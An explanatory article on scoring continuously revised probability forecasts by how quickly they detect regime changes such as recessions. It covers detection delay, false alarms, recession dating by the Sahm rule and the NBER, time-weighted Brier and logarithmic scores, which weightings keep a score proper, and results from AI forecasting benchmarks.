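# Scoring continuously revised forecasts on how quickly they detect regime changes

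## Forecasts that keep changing, and what it means to detect a regime change

A probability forecast attaches a number to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "the United States will be in recession by next June". Some forecasters give the number once, while others revise it every week, day or hour as news comes in. Bank economists do this for recessions, epidemiologists for waves of infection, and traders on prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events, so that the price of a bet serves as a probability) for elections. AI systems now do the same work to much the same standard. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals finished 0.26 points a question ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of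 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

A forecast record is the full sequence of forecasts that one forecaster gives on one question, with the time of each. A revision is the difference between one forecast and the next. Goldman Sachs revised its forecast unusually quickly on 9 April 2025. Its economists put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 65%, citing new tariffs, and said that chance would fall if the White House reversed most of them (quoted in Calculated Risk, *Trump Drops Tariffs to 10%*, 2025). Minutes later the president paused many of the tariffs, and at 2:10 p.m. the bank returned to its earlier forecast of no recession (Washington Examiner, *Goldman Sachs walks back recession prediction after Trump pauses tariffs*, 2025). By the time Washington and Beijing were planning trade talks, the bank's estimate was 45%, Fortune reported.

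A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the data or the outcome. A recession is one example, because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates US recessions, defines a recession as a significant decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months. One bad month for factories does not qualify. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) dated the end of the previous expansion, and so the start of the recession, to December 2007, almost a year earlier. Measuring how quickly a forecaster detected that recession means counting from December 2007, even though nobody could have known the date for certain at the time.

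Detection delay is the time from the change date, when the new regime begins, to the first alarm after it. An alarm occurs when a forecast or statistic first crosses a preset threshold. A false alarm is an alarm during a calm period, a stretch of time with no regime change.

The Sahm rule has produced both timely detections and false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm devised it as a trigger for government stimulus. It raises an alarm when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, the alarm came by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It also came in November 1976, when no recession was under way or about to begin, and again in July 2024. More than two years later, the macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey*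 (2026) most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later.

Economists at the Dallas Fed examined output growth at the time unemployment crossed the half-point threshold. In real recessions, growth had slowed to near zero or turned negative by that quarter, while in the false alarms and near misses the economy kept growing at a solid or strong pace. The rule therefore detects recessions that have begun and gives no early warning of them. The exceptions are December 1959 and October 1969, when the alarm came shortly before a recession and then again during it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), an introduction to the mathematical theory, defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it occurs. By that definition both early alarms were false, though a finance minister might have found them useful.

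### Was the forecast accurate?

People usually judge forecasters on accuracy, using a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. An obvious rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives as an example of a naive one, sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who forecasts 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. This rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average by reporting 80%, but 0.80 by reporting 100%.

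A proper scoring rule is one on which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the most familiar for yes/no questions. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of

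*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The forecaster who believes 80% now expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 80% and 0.20 from reporting 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956.

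A permanent forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful mark to keep in mind.

Scoring a whole record takes one more step. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a common way to do it. The site, which runs public forecasting contests, carries each forecast forward until the forecaster revises it, computes a Brier score for every day with a forecast standing, and averages the daily scores. (It adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so its scale runs from 0 to 2. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 there and 0.09 by the formula above.)

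A forecaster can get a good daily average Brier score by starting with a lucky or well-judged forecast, moving early, moving a long way, or never moving without cause. Measuring only how soon the forecast moved after things changed requires a date for the change, which the Brier score does not use.

### Speed and caution

Detection speed and false alarms have to be judged together, because a forecaster who announces a recession every month will announce the next one without delay, and one who never announces a recession will never raise a false alarm. Statisticians who monitor factories and sensors faced the same problem decades ago. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes it as a choice between being "trigger-happy" and waiting too long, for which the standard remedy is to limit one kind of loss and then minimise the other.

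*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with simulated data. The readings are random numbers with an average of 0 for the first 500 and 0.1 from then on, a shift far too small to see on a plot. The detector keeps a running tally of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the tally crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would catch the change much sooner, but on the same data it gives a false alarm at reading 112, almost 400 readings before the change. The detector is the same at both thresholds, and which one looks better depends on whether you look only at delays or only at false alarms.

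Laboratory studies have found that people lose accuracy both by underreacting to new information and by overreacting to it. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) builds on those findings with data from a four-year tournament that collected more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions, according to the abstract posted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2021). The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the weaker ones made rare, large revisions or restated their first number.

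AI forecasters vary in the same way. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news of January to March 2026 to AI agents one day at a time and let them revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they chose. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until the researchers added prompts that encouraged updating. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions of the models tested. It was also the least overconfident, giving a probability above one half to only 3.7% of its wrong answers, but it still performed poorly. GPT 5.5 came first on accuracy and on the Brier-based score, although it gave a probability of at least one half to 27.4% of its wrong final answers. The models differ in more than how often they revise, so the comparison cannot show that more revising would have improved GLM 5.1's results.

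### Four forecasters on five questions

An invented example makes the conflict exact. Four forecasters, A, B, C and D, answer the same five yes/no questions, each open for 100 days. On one question the regime changes on day 41 and the answer turns out to be yes. On the other four nothing changes and the answer is no. A, B and D open every question at 20%, and they handle the changed question differently:

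- A moves to 80% on day 43.
- B moves to 95% on day 61.
- D moves to 80% on day 41, the day of the change. D also spends 10 days at 80% on each of the four calm questions before going back to 20%.

C says 50% on everything, throughout.

A's daily average on the changed question comes from 42 days at (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and 58 days at (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which add up to 29.2, or 0.292 a day. The same sum for the others gives this ranking on the changed question alone:

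| Forecaster | Moves after the change | Daily-average Brier score, changed question |
|---|---|---|
| C | never | 0.250 |
| D | same day | 0.280 |
| A | 2 days later | 0.292 |
| B | 20 days later | 0.385 |

C wins without detecting anything because of the first 40 days, when the old regime still held and there was no change to detect. On each of those days, a forecast of 20% scored 0.64 and C's 50% scored 0.25. Even a forecaster who opened at 20% and moved to 100% on day 41 would have finished with 0.256, still worse than C's score.

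Yet 20% was a sensible place to start, given that one question in five ended in a yes. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) object that scoring revisions against the final outcome penalises reasonable uncertainty from when the outcome was still open. They instead compare each revision with the movement of the Metaculus crowd over the same interval. This removes the hindsight but makes the crowd the standard, so a forecaster who moves before the crowd loses marks for being early. That penalty could matter in practice, because Goel and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 sometimes led the betting market, as on the Super Bowl winner, though it lagged the market on the choice of Nepal's prime minister.

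Counting the calm questions too mostly fixes the problem with the ranking above. Leaving them out is misleading because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows, forecasters can score well by always predicting calamity if evaluators look only at cases where calamity struck.

| Forecaster | Changed question | Each calm question | All five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
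| A | 0.292 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.385 | 0.040 | 0.109 |
| D | 0.280 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

C drops to last place, as a forecaster who is never informative should. A, who was two days late and raised no false alarms, comes first. Surprisingly, D ranks behind B, even though D was the fastest of the four and B took 20 days to notice the change. Each of the four ranks first on some measure: D on delay, C on the changed question, A on the full set, and B on the last forecast before closing, because only B reached 95% on the event that happened.

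D loses to B because it loses more points through false alarms than it gains on the changed question. Its lead over B on that question is worth 10.5 points, summed over the 100 days. D loses 6 points with each false alarm, because a day at 80% on a question that ends in no scores 0.64, while a day at 20% scores 0.04. Four false alarms therefore lose it 24 points. With only one calm question for each changed one, D would have beaten B, scoring 0.190 to B's 0.213. With two, B would have won narrowly, scoring 0.155 to D's 0.160. The ranking of the two forecasters thus depends on how often regimes change, which has nothing to do with either forecaster's skill.

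The order of B and D in the table also depends on how the Brier score weighs false alarms against late detection, and nobody chose that weighting with epidemics or recessions in mind. A day at 80% on a calm question adds an extra 0.60 to the penalty, as does a day at 20% on the changed question after the change. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* advises choosing a rule that matches one's own view of a good forecast, because different proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. A hospital that needs three weeks to free up beds before a wave of infection might gladly accept four unnecessary preparations in exchange for D's 20 extra days of notice, and for that hospital D should rank above B.

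## Deciding what counts as a regime change and when it happened

In the invented example, we assumed that the regime changed on day 41. In real cases the judge needs another source for the date, such as an event, a threshold fixed in advance, a committee's ruling, or a later statistical fit to the data.

### Events, and the difference between a jump and a change of pace

A regime change is easiest to date when it is defined by an event. If a country bans smoking in public places on 1 January, the date does not depend on hospital figures, and nobody can move it to suit a forecaster. But the ban is only a possible cause of a regime change. Its effect may come months later or not at all, and many regime changes have no single cause.

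Researchers who study the effects of such laws compare the trend before the event with the trend after it. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives the usual equation:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*D* + error

Here *t* is time, *T* is the date of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. *β*₁ is the old rate of growth. *β*₂ is the size of any level shift, a one-off jump after which the old rate of growth continues. *β*₃ is the size of any slope change, a lasting change in the rate of growth.

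A one-time jump in a series and a lasting increase in its growth rate are easy to confuse at first. Suppose a series grows by 2 a month, or 24 a year. If it jumps once by 12, the twelve-month gain rises immediately to 36, stays there for a year, and then drops back to 24. If growth speeds up from 2 to 3 a month, the twelve-month gain climbs by 1 each month, reaches 36 after a year, and stays there. A judge who declares an acceleration when the twelve-month gain reaches 30 will declare one as soon as the jump happens, although growth never sped up, and will date the real acceleration six months late.

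*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* advises researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a change in level, slope or both, and after what lag. Researchers who choose based on the outcome data are more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

### Thresholds

The Sahm rule is a threshold set in advance. Anyone can apply such a rule and get the same answer as soon as the figures are published. But the choice of threshold is partly arbitrary, and a series usually crosses it some time after the change began.

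A popular definition of a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. On 28 July 2022 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reported a second consecutive quarterly fall, and some commentators declared a recession, but the NBER did not. In September 2024 the BEA revised the second-quarter figure from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%, as Axios reported in *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024). Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, argued that this vindicated the NBER's committee. He had served on the committee in 2008, but employment and industrial production, which were growing at the time of the supposed recession, also supported his view.

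Sikand and Zhang (2026) found better thresholds in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*. They measured how far GDP, as first published, had fallen below its recent peak, and tried 4,356 versions of this measure with 2,500 thresholds each. After declaring a recession, a rule could not declare another until the measure had returned to zero, so a wobble during a recovery did not count as a second recession. Of the almost 11 million combinations, 137,457 identified all twelve US recessions from 1947 to 2021 with no false alarms. The two rules they selected dated recessions about three months after the official start on average, and put the probability of a recession in 2022 at practically zero.

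However, many rules are perfect, and twelve recessions are too few to show which threshold is right. A judge who picks a rule after seeing the forecasts therefore has thousands of defensible ones to choose from.

### The NBER's committee

The NBER's committee looks at several monthly series, among them employment, income, consumption, sales and industrial production, with no fixed rule for weighing them. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, it waits until it has no doubt that activity has peaked, and long enough for the standard data revisions to arrive. It has not changed a date it announced since its creation in 1978. The cost is delay:

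| Peak of activity | Announced | Months later | Last month of the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The average delay is 7.3 months for peaks and 15 months for troughs. Sikand and Zhang give 6.3 months for peaks because they count from the month after the peak, which the NBER treats as the first month of the recession.

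The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were over before the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced that they had begun. *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed March 2001 as the latest peak, although the economy had peaked again in December 2007. The committee's announcements come too late to warn of a recession, but its patience makes its dates a good standard for judging how quickly forecasts detected one.

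The NBER committee's discretion can still surprise forecasters. Its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) called the pandemic slump a recession because of its depth and breadth, even if it proved brief. The slump lasted two months. A forecaster who expected it to be that short, and who took literally the NBER's condition of "more than a few months", would have forecast no recession. The episode also doesn't fit well with the idea that a regime change is lasting.

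### Finding the break by fitting the data in segments

Where there is no committee, a judge can look for the break in the data after the fact. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe such methods by three choices: how to measure the fit of each segment, how to search for the breaks, and how heavily to penalise extra breaks. With least squares the procedure runs as follows:

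1. Choose what a segment looks like, for instance a constant level or a straight line.
2. For each possible break date, fit the data before and after it separately, and add up the squared gaps between the data and the fit. This total is the residual sum of squares (RSS).
3. Keep the date with the smallest RSS.
4. Repeat with two breaks, three breaks and so on, and with none.
5. Choose between these fits with a penalty, because extra breaks reduce the RSS even when they only follow noise.

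A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give its general form, which for normally distributed noise comes down to

BIC = *N* ln(RSS/*N*) + *k* ln *N*

plus a constant, where *N* is the number of readings and *k* the number of fitted quantities. The lowest BIC wins.

The ten readings 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 6, 5, 7, 6, 6 can be modelled as segments with constant levels. With no break, the only quantity to fit is the level. Each break adds two more, its date and a new level.

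| Breaks | RSS | *N* ln(RSS/*N*) | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| 1 (after the fifth reading) | 4 | −9.2 | 6.9 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −11.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

One break cuts the RSS from 44 to 4, an improvement much larger than its penalty. A second break improves the fit slightly, but by less than its penalty. Truong and colleagues note that too small a penalty produces false breaks from noise, while too large a penalty misses real ones. They add that the error in a break's estimated date does not generally shrink to zero as the series gets longer. Readings far from the break are evidence that a change happened but do little to identify the exact day.

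The date also depends on the model. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed temperatures in central England since 1659. When they fitted a separate straight line to each segment, the latest break came in 1988. When they required the lines to join, the only break came in 1973. An alarm in 1980 would be eight years early by the first model and seven years late by the second.

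A model that allowed only constant levels fit the recent warming trend as a sequence of level shifts. In 500 simulated series with a steady trend, BIC selected the correct model over one with level shifts only 18% of the time.

Neighbouring readings often resemble each other, which produces runs that look like new regimes. Global temperatures seem to have risen faster since 2015, at about 0.021°C a year instead of 0.015°C. Grantham and colleagues report that, after allowing for the similarity between neighbouring years, the surge is not statistically significant and would need to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

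*Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) is more encouraging. In simulations with realistic correlations, BIC distinguished series with a break from those without one 88% of the time. But the series with a break had 35 years of data on each side of it. People who judge forecasts and researchers who fit breakpoints to measures of AI capability often want to date a change with only a few readings after it.

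### Figures that change after publication

A forecaster has only the figures published so far, but the judge may use figures revised years later. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, counted the revisions to US data since 2000. On average, statisticians revised each payroll figure 12.9 times, each GDP figure 10.3 times and each unemployment rate 1.9 times.

The figures available on a given day are called a vintage. An archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps past vintages, so a judge can look up the latest value published by a given date.

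Revisions to GDP data can make whole recessions appear or disappear. Crump, Giannone and Lucca (2020), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, ran the same dating algorithm on successive vintages of GDP. The algorithm did not detect the 1980 recession until the revisions of the mid-1990s. It detected the 2001 recession in vintages from the early 2000s, but later revisions removed it.

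If a threshold defines the change, the judge should apply it to the figures as first published, because those are the ones forecasters had. If a committee defines it, the judge can keep the committee's date, but any statistical rule that competes with the forecasters should get only the data they had, so that it doesn't benefit from hindsight.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the effect of hindsight in revised data. Agyekum and Obese found that inflation models trained on revised data were about as accurate as models trained on real-time data. But one model relied heavily on a particular price index when trained on revised data and barely used it when trained on real-time data.

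Publication also takes time. The second quarter of 2022 ended on 30 June, but its GDP figure came out on 28 July, so someone who watched only GDP could not have reacted sooner. Reporting the delay both from the change and from the first figures that reflect it separates the forecaster's delay from the publication lag.

### Slow changes and uncertain dates

Some regimes change over weeks or years. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, explains why methods that assume an instant break detect such changes poorly. A detector that keeps re-estimating what is normal gradually includes the early part of the change in its estimate, so it may raise its alarm late or never. Browne's model marks the start and end of a change separately.

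Scoring can use both the onset and the completion of a change. If an epidemic's growth rate starts to rise on 1 March and settles at its new value on 30 April, an alarm on 1 April comes 31 days after onset and 29 days before completion. The alarm counts as a detection because the change was already under way.

The start of a regime change is hard to date when the early drift is tiny. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, count a change only once the series has moved away from its benchmark by an amount, chosen beforehand, that matters in practice. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) shows that, given enough data, a test for a break will report a significant one even in a trend that curves smoothly upwards and so has no break date.

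Abrupt changes can have uncertain dates too. In its December 2008 ruling, the NBER noted that one measure of employment peaked in November 2007, another in December, industrial production in January 2008, and manufacturing and trade sales in June. Suppose that forecaster E raised an alarm in March 2008 and forecaster F in August 2008:

| Change date | E's delay | F's delay |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 4 months | 9 months |
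| December 2007 | 3 months | 8 months |
| January 2008 | 2 months | 7 months |
| June 2008 | false alarm, 3 months early | 2 months |

E leads by five months on each of the first three dates because moving the date changes both delays equally. The comparison fails only when the date is later than E's alarm. Rankings are therefore less sensitive than delays to the choice of date, except when an alarm falls within the range of plausible dates.

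Truong and colleagues describe softening this by accepting detections within a set margin of the true date. A three-month margin would give E credit, but it would also reward a lucky early guess.

Another way is to give each date a weight and average the results. The method in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) could supply the weights. It uses a lower threshold that the indicator has reached without a recession, and an upper threshold above which a rule would have missed a past recession. The true threshold lies somewhere between them. If every value in that range is equally likely, an indicator 40% of the way up the range means a 40% chance that the recession has begun.

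### What to write down before scoring

Each of these choices can move a date by months, and a judge who makes them after seeing the forecasts may favour somebody without meaning to. A forecaster who announced a recession in July 2022 was right by the two-quarter rule on the figures of the day, wrong by the same rule on the figures of 2024, and wrong by the NBER. Before scoring begins, the judge should write down:

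- the series, whether the change to detect is in its level, its slope or both, and the smallest change that counts;
- the event, threshold or committee that fixes the date, or, for a fitted break, the segment model, the penalty, the allowance for correlated readings and the last reading to include;
- the data vintage, and whether delays run from the change or from the first figures that reflect it;
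- the exact starting point, such as the peak month or the month after it;
- for slow changes, how to date onset and completion;
- the range of plausible dates, the weight on each, and how early an alarm may come without counting as false;
- what to do if the committee alters its definition or an agency stops publishing the series;
- how long to wait before calling a period calm, since calm periods need scoring too. The NBER has taken up to 12 months to announce a peak, so an alarm about a US recession should stay unscored for at least a year unless the committee rules sooner.

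## Scoring the whole forecast record with time-weighted scores

Time-weighted scoring averages a forecaster's daily scores over the life of a question, carrying each forecast forward until the next revision. It does not require a date for the regime change. A slow forecaster loses points only for the days spent at an outdated forecast.

If the forecasts *p*₁, *p*₂, … stand for *d*₁, *d*₂, … days on a question that is open for *L* days, the time-averaged Brier score is

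(*d*₁/*L*)(*p*₁ − *y*)² + (*d*₂/*L*)(*p*₂ − *y*)² + …

where *y* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, as before.

### How the platforms do it

Metaculus averages a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. Its baseline score on a yes/no question works out as 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better: a forecast of 50% earns 0 and full confidence in the right answer earns 100. The site's example is a question that is open for five days and ends in a yes:

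| Day | New forecast | Standing forecast | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | −32 |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | +49 |
| 4 | none | 70% | +49 |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | +68 |
| Average | | | +27 |

Metaculus works from exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for a 24th of a day.

Metaculus has explained that it prefers logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%, where many consequential events lie. The logarithmic score also penalizes delay more heavily, relative to false alarms, than the Brier score does. For a forecaster who is at 1% when a rare change comes and later moves to 80%, the logarithmic penalty before averaging is 632 points for each day of delay and 231 for each day of a false alarm at 80%. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.94 and 0.64. The penalty for a late day is therefore 2.7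 times that for a false-alarm day on the logarithmic score, and 1.5 times on the Brier score.

The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, times 100, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero. This helps measure speed because any part of the score that all forecasters share cancels out. In the running example, A and B both forecast 20% until the change on day 41, so those 40 days add nothing to the difference between their scores. But the peer score doesn't penalize forecasters for being slow if they are all equally slow.

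Platforms and researchers differ on how to treat the days before someone's first forecast. Good Judgment Open gives no Brier score for missed days and averages over the rest. The site is the public successor to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. If a fifth forecaster joins the changed question on day 43 with 80%, their average is 0.04, while forecaster A, who moved to 80% on the same day but had been forecasting since the start, gets 0.292.

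Researchers usually fill the gap with the crowd's median score. Earlier analyses of the IARPA tournament did this, as did *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) for a later tournament and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). With the median score of A, B, C and D filled in for the first 42 days, the latecomer scores 0.288, almost the same as A.

On its leaderboards, Good Judgment Open subtracts the crowd's median score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by the participation rate, the share of possible days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing. Metaculus calls the equivalent measure "coverage" and scores missed days as 0. Good Judgment Open doesn't let forecasters withdraw from a question, because they could otherwise delete a forecast as soon as it began to look bad.

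### What a day of delay costs

On the changed question, B's average daily penalty is 0.093 higher than A's. B stayed at 20% for 18 days longer than A, which added 0.60 to its penalty on each of those days, or 0.108 averaged over 100 days. B then moved to 95% while A stayed at 80%, which made B's penalty 0.0375 lower than A's on each of 40 days and reduced the gap by 0.015.

Each day of delay adds to a forecaster's average penalty the difference between the penalties at the old and new forecasts, divided by the length of the question in days. The same delay therefore matters less on longer questions. On a question that ran for a year, the same 18 days would add only 0.030 to B's average penalty. When forecasters are compared on questions of different lengths, delay hurts those with longer questions less. Adding up the daily scores instead of averaging them removes that effect, but then the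 longest questions dominate the total.

Time averaging also penalizes forecasters who don't lower their forecasts as quiet days pass. If a change is equally likely to come on any remaining day, a 20% chance over 100 days should fall to 11% after 50 quiet days and to 2% after 90. Suppose B had lowered its forecasts on this schedule but still noticed the change only on day 61. Its score would have been worse on the changed question (0.440 instead of 0.385) and better on each calm question (0.014 instead of 0.040). Over all five questions, its score would have improved from 0.109 to about 0.100, halfway to A's 0.090, even though B detected the change no sooner.

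Metaculus chose time averages because they encourage updating, which keeps its public forecasts current. It concedes that this burden is a drawback, since someone may score badly for lack of time rather than lack of judgment. The alternatives it has considered include ranking people on their forecast at the end of a question's opening days, or a tenth of the way through the question. Either would spare busy forecasters the updating but would not measure how quickly anyone noticed a later change.

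AI agents have time to update, but old forecasts hurt their scores too. Goel and colleagues started several agents from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus, and let them revise as the news came in. Even GPT 5.5 finished below zero on the Brier-based score, where zero is the score for giving no forecast. In another test, GPT 5.5 got 31.2% of questions right when it answered each one afresh one day before it closed, against 24.8% when it revised its forecasts through the simulation. Old forecasts may not explain the whole gap, since the model also got a separate prompt for each question when it answered afresh.

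### Which weights keep the score proper

A plain time average gives every day the same weight. A judge who cares about speed may want to give some days more weight, but whether that is safe depends on when the weights become known.

Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* on a day with weight *w*. If *w* is already settled, the expected penalty is *w* times the ordinary one:

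*w*[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

Multiplying by a fixed number doesn't move the minimum, so the best report is still *q*. This holds for each day separately, so it holds for the sum. Metaculus makes the same point by treating each day, or each second, as a separate question whose weight the judge must decide in advance.

Weights can also depend on events, as long as they use only information available at the time. A judge could announce that days count double whenever unemployment has risen 0.3 points from its low. The forecaster would know the weight on those days and would still do best by reporting *q*.

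When the weights respond to news, a time-weighted score encourages honest forecasts only from people who can revise when the weights change. Suppose an analyst believes on Monday that an event has a 20% chance of happening, and won't look again until Friday. There is a one in four chance that alarming news on Tuesday will raise the probability to 60% and double the weight of the following days. Without the news, the probability falls to about 7%. The analyst's best standing forecast for those days is 28% rather than 20%, because the days count double if the news arrives, which is also when the event is more likely.

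Weights that depend on the outcome distort every report. Let questions that end in a yes have weight *w* and all others weight 1. The expected penalty is

*wq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest at

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *w* = 2 and a true chance of 20%, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. Exaggerating the chance to 33% reduces the expected penalty to 0.267, from 0.288 for an honest forecast of 20%.

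| Weight on questions where the change came | Best report for a true 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |
| only those questions count | 100% |

Lerch and colleagues give the general result for forecasts of quantities: the best report is the forecaster's true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to one.

This rules out giving extra weight to the weeks just after a change, which looks like the obvious way to reward speed. Nobody knows during those weeks that they will count extra, and a question where nothing changes has no such weeks. Doubling their weight therefore doubles the penalty for a low forecast only where that forecast proves wrong, so forecasters would score best by always forecasting too high.

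The day-by-day argument shows that each report should be honest. Pruss (2026), in *Forward-looking scoring rules*, proves for a simple setting that forecasters also can't improve their expected later scores by starting from beliefs other than their own. He compares keeping one's present beliefs with switching to different ones, where either set is then updated by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. By a known theorem, no plan for responding to evidence has a better expected score than updating one's actual beliefs, so the switch can't improve the expected score at any later moment. Adding up the scores over a lifetime therefore gives a proper score.

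Pruss notes that his proof assumes a fixed number of moments, whereas people die at random times. He leaves open whether the result still holds when the number of moments is random. Many forecasting questions also end at a random time, because they close when the event happens.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually judges forecasters as in the last row of the weight table, where only changed questions count. After a crisis, newspapers look for whoever predicted it, which favours people who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They mention the Italian seismologists who were convicted in 2012 after the L'Aquila earthquake and acquitted by the Supreme Court in Rome three years later.

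Their simulation draws 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A good forecaster reports the predictable part of each outcome, and an "extremist" reports the same value plus 2.5. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster misses by an average of 0.64 and the extremist by 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster misses by an average of 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16. The extremist's advantage on those outcomes is largest when little of each outcome is predictable. When most of each outcome is predictable, the good forecaster does better even on those outcomes.

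The same thing happened with real data when Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which turns a forecast of a quantity into many yes/no forecasts, one for each possible threshold ("will growth be below 1%?", "below 1.1%?" and so on), and adds up their Brier scores. For growth four quarters ahead, a flexible model whose coefficients drift over time scored 0.329, better than the 0.359 of a simple model with fixed coefficients. But on roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simple model did better, scoring 0.870 against 0.970.

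They recommend scoring all cases. A judge who cares most about slumps can still give more weight to the thresholds that define a slump, so that the forecast probability of growth below 0.1% counts but the probability of growth below 3% doesn't. The same weights apply in good and bad quarters, which keeps the score proper. On this threshold-weighted CRPS, the flexible model again scored better than the simple one, 0.062 to 0.068 (lower is better).

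A judge can also safely select cases by what the forecaster said, for example by taking every day on which the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more and checking how often the change came.

Threshold weights help less with rare events than one would hope. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecaster. If no observation reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gives the region beyond it the lower probability always gets the better score. For example, over a decade without a recession, a score based only on recession-sized falls in output will favour the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability.

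### Questions that close when the event happens

A question such as "will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve early only as yes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that averaging scores over the days such a question was open unintentionally introduces the outcome weights described in the previous sections.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question ends in a no after a year. The first two weeks make up the entire score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The opening forecast therefore counts 26 times as much on a yes, so a forecaster who knows the true chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting (26 × 0.1)/(26 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 74%.

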